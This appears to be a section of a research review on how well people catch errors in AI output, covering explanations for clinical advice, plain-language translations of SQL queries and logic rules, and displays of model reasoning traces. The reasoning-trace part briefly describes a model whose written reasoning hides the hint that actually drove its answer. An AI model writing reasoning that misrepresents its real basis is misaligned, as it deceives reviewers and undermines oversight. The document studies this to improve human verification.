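Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) against 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a significant difference. The doctors followed the unsafe recommendations for the blood-pressure drug much less closely than the safe ones, so most of them evidently saw the danger, possibly because they already knew the dose was wrong.

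The sample was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. The design also gave the doctors little reason to look harder, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. This objection applies less to the result on ratings. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more. In the same group's earlier experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), showing the most important inputs alongside an AI suggestion did not make the suggestion more influential. Doctors' ratings of the explanation likewise did not predict whether it had affected their prescriptions.

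Explanations can draw attention in other settings, but they can take it away from the material being checked. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations attracted significantly more of the participants' gaze, and participants looked correspondingly less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking. They welcomed the explanations but accepted about as much of the advice as they did without them.

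### The case for prose

The best evidence that prose improves decisions comes from an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). In it, 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the verdicts, and others also saw short prose explanations.

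Prose explanations raised the share of the AI's right verdicts that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong verdicts they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was not significant. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points. Taken at face value, these figures mean that prose would improve accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Prose therefore reduced under-reliance with little measurable increase in over-reliance. However, it did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, since its effect on following the AI did not differ significantly between the two.

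The same mechanism gives a worse result when the extra agreement is with wrong predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or school results with the help of GPT-4o. Adding a neutrally worded explanation to the AI's prediction made people follow it significantly more often but did not significantly change their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the additional agreement was with wrong predictions. The paper's response times can't show whether prose was slower to use, because timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared on screen.

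Doctors too seem more willing to follow advice in familiar language. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) found that a clinical explanation raised acceptance more than results alone or results with SHAP. In Berger and colleagues' model, greater acceptance helps only where the AI is more accurate than its users. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that the most popular display combined a written report with a box around the relevant area. Across all the displays tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

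Reviewers given prose explanations have caught errors best when they could compare the text with something else on the screen. In the chest X-ray experiment, adding a heat map removed the weakness that text alone had when the AI's advice was wrong. The trainees in *Co-Annotator* asked for a closer link between text and image. A feature that let them click on a piece of the AI's text and see the part of the image it came from was rated most helpful by three of the four.

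## Queries and formulas compared with plain-language translations

Sometimes the suggestion is in a technical language. For example, an AI system may turn an analyst's English question into a database query, or an engineer's description of how a robot should behave into a logical formula. The reviewer then has to decide whether the result means what they asked for. Software can test whether a query runs, but not whether it matches the request, because, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out, only the user knows what they intended.

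A plain-language translation might help. It restates a suggestion, whereas the prose explanations of X-rays and loan decisions gave reasons for one. The example below uses a real request and a real mistake from Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, but the translations are invented. In that study, four of the ten people using an AI query writer submitted a query with this kind of mistake.

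| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Request | How many authors are named Adam? |
| Faulty query | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM author WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'` |
| Faithful translation | Count the authors whose name contains the letters "Adam" anywhere. |
| Loose translation | Count the authors named Adam. |

The percent signs stand for any characters before or after "Adam", so the query also counts Douglas Adams and Ansel Adams. It returns 39 instead of the correct 21. The query runs without an error and 39 is believable, so nothing in the result reveals the mistake. Someone who reads the faithful translation might think of surnames. The loose translation repeats the request almost word for word, so carefully comparing it with the request will only make the reader more confident that the query is right.

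A plain-language translation can also hide duplicate counting. *SpotIt* (2025), a paper on testing generated queries, describes a query meant to count male patients who met certain conditions. It counted duplicates because the same patient could appear several times in the table of examinations. Translating the query as "count the patients" would hide this fault, while "count the examination records" would reveal it.

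### What a translation can hide

A reviewer who reads only the translation can't catch a fault that it leaves out. Let *h* be the share of faulty queries whose translation hides the fault, and *k* the share of visible faults that the reviewer notices. The reviewer then catches

(1 − *h*)·*k*

of all faulty queries. If *h* is 0.4, a perfect reader still misses 40% of them, and a reader who notices 70% of visible faults catches 42%. Clearer writing may raise *k* but does nothing about *h*. A translation can also misdescribe a query that is right, in which case the reviewer may reject it or "fix" it into a wrong one.

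The size of *h* depends on how the software produces the translation. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes STEPS, a tool that translates queries by fixed rules. It uses SQL's grammar to split the query into clauses and replaces each keyword with a set phrase, so SELECT becomes "Return" and ORDER BY becomes "Sort the records based on". It then lists the clauses in the order the database executes them, which differs from the order people write them in.

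These rules don't use the original request, so they can't add the user's intention to the description, but they can omit detail. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a later tool that uses the same method. One step in the paper's example reads "Merge data in table flight and table travel", which leaves out the columns the database uses to match rows from the two tables. A query that matched the wrong columns could produce the same sentence.

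Language models write more natural translations, but these are less certain to describe the query on the screen. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the model that writes a formula also explains it, linking parts of the requirement to parts of the formula. If the model misreads the requirement, its explanation may well repeat the mistake. The explanation may also describe the formula the requirement called for instead of the one the model wrote.

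*claimcheck* (2026) tries to prevent this by hiding the requirement from the model that translates the formal text back into English. In one case the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the back-translation described removing the last. The formal text had already passed verification, which only compares the program with the formal text. Another AI model compares the back-translation with the requirement, so the method doesn't test human reviewers.

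Reviewers can also miss errors when they read the formal text directly. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications in the proof language Lean, describes an easy mistake with the order of operations. Lean groups "and" more tightly than "implies", so a missing pair of brackets can leave a rule that places no constraint on the items it is supposed to govern. An expert can read such a formula and see the intended rule instead of the one written. A mechanical translation that kept the grouping might reveal the problem.

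Some researchers want to hide the formal text from users entirely. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) describes a system in which a person poses a mathematical problem in ordinary language, a language model formalizes it, and fixed rules translate the result back. This is convenient, but the user can check only the translation.

### People who can read SQL

Ipeirotis and Zheng randomly assigned 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL either to write queries by hand or to use a commercial tool, built on GPT-4o, that showed its query in an editable window. Everyone attempted the same 12 tasks, with hints about which columns to use.

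The AI group took 31% less time per query but answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. With ten people in each group, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Part of the gap came from one session in which the tool kept timing out. Without that participant, the figures were 50% and 64%. The two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour.

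Of the AI group's 65 wrong answers in the study, 34 came from queries that ran cleanly and returned a plausible result, and participants didn't catch the errors. Among the 11 participants with usable audio recordings, satisfied remarks during a task did not reliably predict a right answer, whichever method they were using. Being able to read SQL evidently didn't make these mistakes obvious. The study had no planted errors and no plain-language display, so it doesn't directly measure how well people check a query.

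### Finding a fault and fixing it

In *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared several aids for people working with faulty queries. An extended paper, *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, reports the experiment in detail. The 26 participants ranged from people who knew no SQL to experienced users, and each had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as possible. All the queries contained real mistakes made by AI models.

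The software randomly assigned each query one of four displays. The simplest let participants edit the SQL with no further help. Another was based on *DIY*, a tool that describes the query step by step, shows results on a small sample of the data, and offers drop-down menus for replacing wrong terms. The other two were a diagram of the query's structure and a chatbot that asked about doubtful parts.

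| Display | Queries repaired correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SQL only | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds |

Neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between the displays overall. On easy queries, however, plain SQL was fastest, at 32 seconds, compared with 56 for the explanation, 79 for the diagram and 96 for the chatbot.

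Two decisions in the analysis make this null result harder to interpret. When participants ignored the aid, Ning and colleagues counted the task under "SQL only". Experienced users ignored the step-by-step explanation on about half of their queries, while novices used it on 86%, so the groups being compared were no longer purely random. Ning and colleagues also excluded queries that participants left unchanged, which were under 10% of the total. Participants may have mistaken some of these for correct queries. Because of this exclusion, and because the set contained no correct queries, the experiment measures repair and can't show how often participants accept faulty queries.

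The questionnaire suggests why the explanation didn't raise accuracy. Most participants said it helped them find the wrong part of a query, but half said it was no use for fixing the error. The menus could only swap one term for another, so participants had to edit the SQL by hand to add or remove a clause, with little help in checking their edits. Such a display might lower the wrong acceptance rate without helping people correct the queries they reject. However, the questionnaire answers are only ratings, and the experiment did not score finding and fixing errors separately. The explanation was still the favorite, with 13 of the 26 participants ranking it most useful.

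### Explanations that people can edit

STEPS lets people repair the query by rewriting its description. If a step reads "Keep the records where month is January" and the user wanted the first quarter, they change the sentence. The software edits the SQL directly for simple substitutions, such as a different column name, and uses a trained model to rewrite only the affected clause for anything more complex. That model reproduced the intended clause exactly in 90.6% of tests, so a correct edit to the description can still produce the wrong SQL.

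SQLucid also links the description to the data. Pointing at a column name in the text highlights that column in the database, and clicking on a step shows the records that remain after that step.

Similar experiments tested STEPS with 24 participants and SQLucid with 30. Participants had ten minutes per tool to complete eight tasks. For each task, they typed a question, received a query that might be wrong, and decided for themselves when the task was finished. A finished task with a wrong query therefore means the participant accepted an error. The comparison tools were DIY, with its explanations and menus, and MISP, the chatbot from the repair experiment.

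| Tool | Tasks finished (STEPS study) | Finished tasks that were right | Tasks finished (SQLucid study) | Finished tasks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (MISP) | 3.0 | 57% | 3.0 | 56% |
| Explanation with menus (DIY) | 5.4 | 68% | 5.4 | 67% |
| Editable explanation | 6.7 | 86% | 6.6 | 85% |

About a third of the finished queries were still wrong with the menus, compared with about one in seven with editable explanations. But the two experiments may not be independent, so it seems safer to treat them as one piece of evidence. Their results are nearly identical, and both papers report an average session of 79 minutes and quote almost the same remark from a participant labelled P12.

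Plain language does not explain the whole improvement, because DIY also explains queries in plain language. The larger difference is in what people can do once they have found an error. Tian and colleagues tested this for STEPS by simulating a user who spots every error and describes every correction perfectly. Starting from a model that got 57.6% of queries right, this user reached only 64.7% with DIY's menus but 97.9% with editable explanations.

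A smaller experiment with eight people removed SQLucid's extra features one at a time. Participants got 81.6% of the tasks they finished right with only the editable text, and 84.3% with every feature on. They also finished more tasks with the full version (6.4 versus 4.9) and felt more confident. The extra features seem mainly to have saved time, but eight people are too few to rule out a useful effect on accuracy.

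People at every level of expertise did better with SQLucid.

| Participants' knowledge of SQL | Right answers with MISP | With DIY | With SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Basic | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Fluent | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

The gain over DIY was about two tasks in each group, so the benefit was not limited to beginners. Experts in the repair experiment often ignored the explanations, but they could edit the SQL, which many of them found quicker. In the STEPS study, participants could see the SQL but not change it, and none of the tools in the SQLucid comparison was a plain SQL editor. Whether experts do better editing a description than editing the query itself remains untested.

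A plain-language description can be faithful to a query and still not reveal an error. SQLucid reports that its first author tried 100 tasks with the tool and solved 89. In one of the failures, the request was about French citizens, and the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored it as "France". A description such as "keep the people whose citizenship is French" would match both the request and the query, so a reviewer could find the error only by looking at the data.

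### Rules that have to hold in every case

A rule for a robot is much harder to review than a database query, because the rule has to work for every path the robot might take, while a query does one thing to one set of data. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. Its operator F means that a condition holds at some point in an interval, and G means that it holds throughout.

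Suppose a robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent, and an AI system suggests the rule

F₍₀,₃₀₎ (robot is at the goal)

A faithful translation would be "at some point in the first 30 steps, the robot is at the goal". This is easy to understand, but the rule is still unsafe because it permits a path right past an opponent. The reviewer has to understand the symbols and also notice that a second rule is missing, such as G₍₀,₃₀₎ (robot is more than one space from every opponent).

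In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could tell if rules for a simulated game of capture the flag were valid. A rule was valid only if every plan it allowed would win. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases from a pool of 60, answering that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan.

The rules appeared in three formats: the raw formula, an English translation with each condition on its own line and indents to show which conditions belonged together, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English text and were split on the tree, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Mean accuracy was 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three answers.

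More often than not, participants judged valid rules correctly but made the dangerous mistake of accepting rules that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were just as confident when wrong as when right, although greater familiarity went with somewhat higher scores. The researchers found a similar bias when they re-analysed an earlier experiment in which students and researchers judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula.

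Researchers had mostly assumed that people can read such rules. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic systems as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone besides the paper's own authors.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the reviewers instead of the display. They asked 55 people to judge ten sets of rules for a simpler game, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. A control group just gave their answers. The other participants first had to draw paths that the robot could take, either three winning paths to call the rules valid or one losing path to call them invalid. For some of these participants, the software also checked that each path obeyed the rules.

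| Group | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. Scores were higher than in 2023, but that isn't evidence of progress, because guessing between two answers already gives 50%. When the rules were unsafe, participants who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules, which fits the earlier suggestion that people stop too soon. They had found real examples of the robot winning, but three winning paths don't prove that the paths they didn't draw would also win. One participant took the opposite approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught.

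Hurley and colleagues propose that software could search for such cases and show reviewers paths that only just satisfy the rules. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system whose users don't have to read formulas at all. The system shows examples of behavior, the user labels each one acceptable or unacceptable, and the software discards every candidate formula inconsistent with the label. For the query about authors, the system would instead show some of the 39 people it counted. A reviewer who saw Douglas Adams on that list could judge whether he belonged there without knowing what a percent sign means in SQL.

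## Showing the model's reasoning: full text, summary, steps or diagram

In a reasoning trace, a language model restates the problem, tries an approach, goes back over it and sometimes starts again before it answers. The trace can be long even when the question is easy. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave the model DeepSeek-R1 a paragraph about a medieval war and asked how many years separated the end of a truce in 1410 from a peace treaty in 1422. The subtraction takes one line, but 88% of the steps in the trace came from a phase in which the model rechecked and refined an answer it had already reached.

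A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the reasoning trace it writes before answering can affect the answer. But the trace isn't a record of how the network reached the answer. If an exam question comes with a note that a professor favours option B, a model might choose B because of the note, yet write a page of algebra that ends at B and never mentions the note. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites earlier evidence that written reasoning can misrepresent the factors that determined an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments that found only a loose connection between whether a trace is correct and whether its answer is correct.

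A reviewer can still use such a trace. If every step of a calculation is valid and the steps lead to the answer, the answer is right, however the network produced it. This only helps with steps the reviewer can check, and those may be few when the subject is unfamiliar.

Users often see an edited version of the trace. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), the apps of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed a summary in March 2026, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. A summary can hide an error. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the trace works through an integral line by line, but the summary reads "After performing the necessary calculations, we find" and gives the result, so someone who read only the summary could not spot a mistake in the calculations.

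Software can also generate an explanation afterwards, from the question and the answer alone, and the result may look just like a trace.

### Planted errors in school mathematics

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that layout matters. In the study, 125 undergraduates at two American universities each checked ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The solutions had four to seven steps, so they were much tidier than the long trace of a reasoning model.

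One problem was to find the area in square feet of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The plain-text display gave the solution in ordinary prose. The interactive text revealed one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. The pseudo-code display wrote each step as a line of a simple program and kept a running list of the values. The graph had a box for each quantity and links for the operations connecting them. If a solution treated six inches as 0.6 feet, the mistake would appear on a single link.

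| Display | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on the first two measures. They did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that a graph works better than well-organised text. The evidence for time savings is weaker still, since no pair of displays differed significantly in time and times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 40 seconds in every group. The paper reports a significant overall test for time, but the statistic is identical to the ones it gives for accuracy and for finding the faulty step, which looks like a copying mistake.

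The "judged correctly" column needs care too, because nine of the ten solutions each person saw were faulty. A participant who rejected everything without reading would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. The paper's abstract calls these figures error detection rates, but each one mixes nine parts detection with one part recognition of a correct solution. With *D* for the share of faulty solutions that people reject and *F* for the share of correct ones that they reject by mistake,

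accuracy = 0.9·*D* + 0.1·(1 − *F*)

*F* must lie between 0 and 1, so *D* is between 71% and 82% for plain text and between 84% and 95% for the graph. These ranges don't overlap, so people with the graph rejected more of the faulty solutions, regardless of how they judged the correct ones.

They are unlikely to have done so only by becoming more suspicious of everything, given the results for locating errors. Someone who rejects a solution on a hunch and guesses among four to seven steps will be right at most a quarter of the time. If the plain-text group had rejected every faulty solution it missed and guessed the step, the share of faulty steps it found would have risen by about seven points, but the graph group was 19 points ahead. At least some people in the graph group must have understood the solutions better.

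The experiment can't show whether the graph also led people to reject more correct solutions (false alarms). Each person saw only one correct solution, which makes about 31 such judgements per display. With so few, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 10% to 30%. A much smaller rise would matter in practice. If false alarms stayed the same, the graph's advantage in detecting errors would be about 13 points. With a tool that makes mistakes in 5 of every 100 solutions, reviewers would then catch fewer than one extra error per 100 solutions, whereas a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate would add about one needless rejection.

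Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that they wanted to cover nine types of error without tiring people. They argue that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions. But they could have given each person five faulty and five correct solutions and rotated the error types between people.

The interactive displays differed from plain text in more than layout. Each put the problem next to the solution, listed the key numbers and gave every quantity its own colour. Any of these features could have produced the improvement, including the list of key numbers, which the plain-text group didn't have. The participants also knew far more mathematics than the problems required. The displays helped them apply knowledge they already had, which doesn't show that the same displays would help someone who couldn't have solved the problems.

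### Six ways of writing the reasoning

Lim and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their experiment, simple step-by-step text did best, ahead of several more elaborate formats.

The researchers had GPT-5 answer questions in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge using six kinds of prompt, each producing a different style of reasoning. In one style the model gives a direct answer with little working, and in another it reasons step by step. In a third, it solves the problem several times, and the display shows one of the solutions that reached the most common answer, with a score for how often the attempts agreed. In the other three, the model writes a plan and then follows it, divides the problem into smaller questions, or starts from a general template and fills it in.

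In the part of the study about errors, each of the 50 participants saw one problem written in all six styles, in random order. Some versions were correct and others contained one planted error.

| Style of reasoning | False alarms on correct versions | Found the faulty step | Share preferring it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Step by step | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
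| Most common answer | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Template | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

The main results show whether people picked the right step, which is a stricter test than whether they noticed any error at all in a faulty version. They don't report that detection rate separately.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which format best helped them catch errors. The plan was the most popular format, but people who read it found the faulty step only 57% of the time. Participants most often chose the smaller questions as the best style for locating errors (13 of 50). People did locate errors well with that style, but they also raised the most false alarms. Participants do seem to have recognised some of the strengths of step-by-step text, though, which they rated easiest to understand and most worth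 relying on.

The differences in false alarms are weak evidence because they rest on few judgements. Each participant judged each style once, so each style received about 50 judgements, split between correct and faulty versions. Two false alarms in 26 judgements would give the 7.7% rate, and five in 24 would give the 20.8% rate. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests for the comparison. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% for finding the faulty step is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

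Even that gap may be partly due to the materials. For the general-knowledge questions, the researchers planted errors only in the versions with smaller questions or a template, so those two styles were tested on a different mix of tasks from the rest. Participants also saw the same problem six times, which seldom happens to reviewers at work. By the third or fourth version, they could have known the answer, and a wrong number would have stood out against the earlier versions.

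Plain text was the worst display in one experiment and the best in another, partly because the term "plain text" covered different formats. The text in Lim and colleagues' study was divided into steps that participants could refer to by number. In that respect, it was closer to Zhou and colleagues' interactive text than to their prose baseline.

The two experiments also changed different parts of the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues redrew one solution without changing its reasoning. Lim and colleagues used a new prompt for each style, which changed the wording, the amount of detail and the steps themselves, while the page stayed static. A plan adds sentences that a reviewer has to read and compare with what follows. If the plan is sensible but the arithmetic after it is wrong, the plan doesn't help the reviewer find the mistake. Coloured quantities and a graph, by contrast, show where each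 number came from.

Finally, the two studies scored reviewers differently. Zhou and colleagues' accuracy measure hardly penalises false alarms, so if their interactive displays caused as many as some of Lim and colleagues' structured styles did, the accuracy scores would barely change. The results are compatible if organising a given piece of reasoning helps people check it but adding more reasoning often doesn't. An experiment that showed each style of reasoning both as static text and as a graph would test this directly.

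### When reviewers can't check the steps

Palod and colleagues chose problems whose answers their participants would struggle to check. The questions came from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants, high-school graduates recruited online, knew the vocabulary but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

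The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups saw the answer with one addition: the full trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against. DeepSeek V3, a separate model, wrote both kinds of explanation after the answer was produced, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries.

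The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of the answers people judged correct that were wrong. If someone approves ten answers and four are wrong, their false trust is 40%. This differs from the wrong acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people approved. The two can move in different directions. Someone who approves more right answers lowers their false trust even if they approve just as many wrong ones.

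The published precision and recall yield the wrong acceptance rate. Recall is the share of right answers that people accept, or *a* in the notation for acceptance rates. Precision, *P*, is the share of accepted answers that are right. Because half the answers were wrong, *P* = *a*/(*a* + *w*), and so

*w* = *a*·(1 − *P*)/*P*

For the answer alone, *a* is 0.609 and *P* is 0.533, which gives a *w* of about 0.53. The table also lists discrimination (*d′*) and readiness to accept (*c*, where a more negative value means greater readiness).

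| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| With full trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| With summary | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| With one-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| With arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

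The paper also publishes wrong acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by about a point at most.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't support this for traces. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2, whereas a display that only persuaded people would raise both by similar amounts. People who saw the trace told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation, and the two groups were equally accurate. But readers of the trace accepted more answers of both kinds, while readers of the two-sided explanation were about as cautious as people who saw only the answer.

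Traces also did not increase false trust as the paper defines it. False trust was 47.3% with the answer alone and lower with all four kinds of added text, including 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with arguments for and against. The complaint about persuasion fits the one-sided explanation better, since it had the highest wrong acceptance rate, although people still told right answers from wrong ones somewhat better with it than with no explanation.

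All of these comparisons are uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements and could be off by ten points in either direction. In the paper's statistical model, the two-sided explanation led to higher accuracy than the answer alone (*p* = 0.032) and to fewer wrong acceptances than the one-sided explanation (*p* = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the 15 comparisons in the analysis. Traces and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly in accuracy or in wrong acceptances. Some explanation probably helped a little, but the study doesn't show which kind helped most.

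The choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation then depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. If both acceptance rates stayed the same and only 20% of answers were wrong, people with the trace would judge about 70% of answers correctly and let through 11 wrong answers per 100, while people with the two-sided explanation would judge about 65% correctly and let through 9. Approving every answer unread would score 80%, which shows how little any of these displays helped people who couldn't do the problems.

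### Ratings of helpfulness

After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. The one-sided explanation did best, with 83% of responses favourable, even though another model had written it after the answer was given. The trace did worst, with 56.5%.

Palod and colleagues break down accuracy by these ratings, and the percentages contain enough information to recover the underlying counts.

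| Participant's rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Trace not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Both sides helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| Both sides not helpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

When participants called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, but they rejected most of the wrong answers when they called it unhelpful. The pattern reversed with arguments on both sides, where participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones if they found the text helpful. This is the best evidence for the paper's view that the two displays work differently, even though they led to the same overall accuracy.

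The study doesn't show that a satisfying trace makes people careless. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so someone who had already approved an answer may have called its trace helpful for that reason. Traces that people disliked also accompanied wrong answers somewhat more often (56% of the time, against 45% for traces they liked), so a confusing trace may have given readers a useful warning. A smooth summary could remove that warning. People with summaries scored lower than people with full traces, though not significantly.

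The two-sided explanation also has a weakness, because the model had to write arguments against every answer, including the right ones. For one correct answer to an integral, it listed possible slips, such as a sign error that would have led to a different option, but did not attribute any of them to the AI. Such a list is useful only if the objections tend to be stronger when the answer is wrong, and otherwise it just makes people more hesitant.

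Hesitation might do harm when people already know the answer. Participants who said they did were 80% accurate with the answer alone and 61.5% accurate with both sides. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time were 47.4% accurate with the answer alone and 64.0% accurate with both sides. Participants who said they couldn't solve the problem did about equally well with the trace (58.9%) and with both sides (56.7%), and worse with the answer alone (46.7%). The group who said they knew the answer was small, so its figures are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that explanations are most useful to someone who can follow an argument but hasn't worked out the answer.

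### Diagrams for very long traces

None of these experiments had participants use a diagram to check a trace of a hundred steps or more. Felder and colleagues built ReTrace to make such traces easier to read. A second language model divides the trace into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. It also writes a short summary of each phase. One version shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and another lays them out on a timeline. In both, users can click from the summaries to the original text.

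Eighteen people used two kinds of diagram and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. They described the model's strategy somewhat better with the diagrams (median score 1.5 out of 2) than with the text (1.0). They also rated the work as less demanding with the diagrams, significantly so with the block diagram. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". The formats differed most when people estimated how much of the trace consisted of checking. The median estimate was off by 14.6 percentage points with the text and by 0.3 with either diagram, but this is weak evidence of better understanding because the diagrams displayed the percentage.

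ReTrace measured comprehension and did not test whether people catch errors. Participants did judge whether the model's answer was correct, but the questions were so easy that 16 or 17 of the 18 judged correctly with each display. Task times didn't differ significantly either. Seventeen of the 18 preferred one of the diagrams to the text, which would matter if diagrams led people to read traces they would otherwise skip. One participant said they sometimes give up on reading a raw trace.

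After seeing the structure of the model's reasoning, most participants said that understanding the process made them more confident, but some became more doubtful when they noticed how often the model went back over its work. The study can't show which reaction was justified.

Chen and colleagues designed their tool, ReasonDiag, to point out errors directly. It splits a reasoning trace into sentences and identifies which earlier statements each one depends on. It checks factual claims by searching the web, and logical steps by translating them into formulas for a program that tests whether the conclusion follows. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs from each one to the later steps that rely on it.

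Sixteen people used the tool on two flawed traces and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 6.0 for judging whether a solution was correct. The study measured only their opinions of how well the tool supported them, not their comprehension or how well they caught errors. It had no comparison group working from plain text, and the paper doesn't report how many errors participants found.

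When Chen and colleagues compared the automatic checker with human annotations of 13 traces, it found about 80% of the faulty statements on average, but only about 31% of the statements it flagged were really faulty. They argue that false flags are better than missed errors, because a reviewer can dismiss a false flag more easily than search a long trace for an unmarked error. This is worth testing properly, because reviewers who see so many false flags might check each one, stop paying attention to them, or reject good reasoning because so much of it is marked in red.

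The arcs can make this worse, because when the checker wrongly flags an early statement, it also flags the steps that depend on it. These inherited flags made up 44% of all false flags. In one trace, 18 consecutive steps turned red because a web search had found a claim that resembled the model's statement but wasn't equivalent to it. At a glance, the solution appears full of mistakes, but a reviewer can dismiss all 18 flags at once by tracing the arcs back to that statement.

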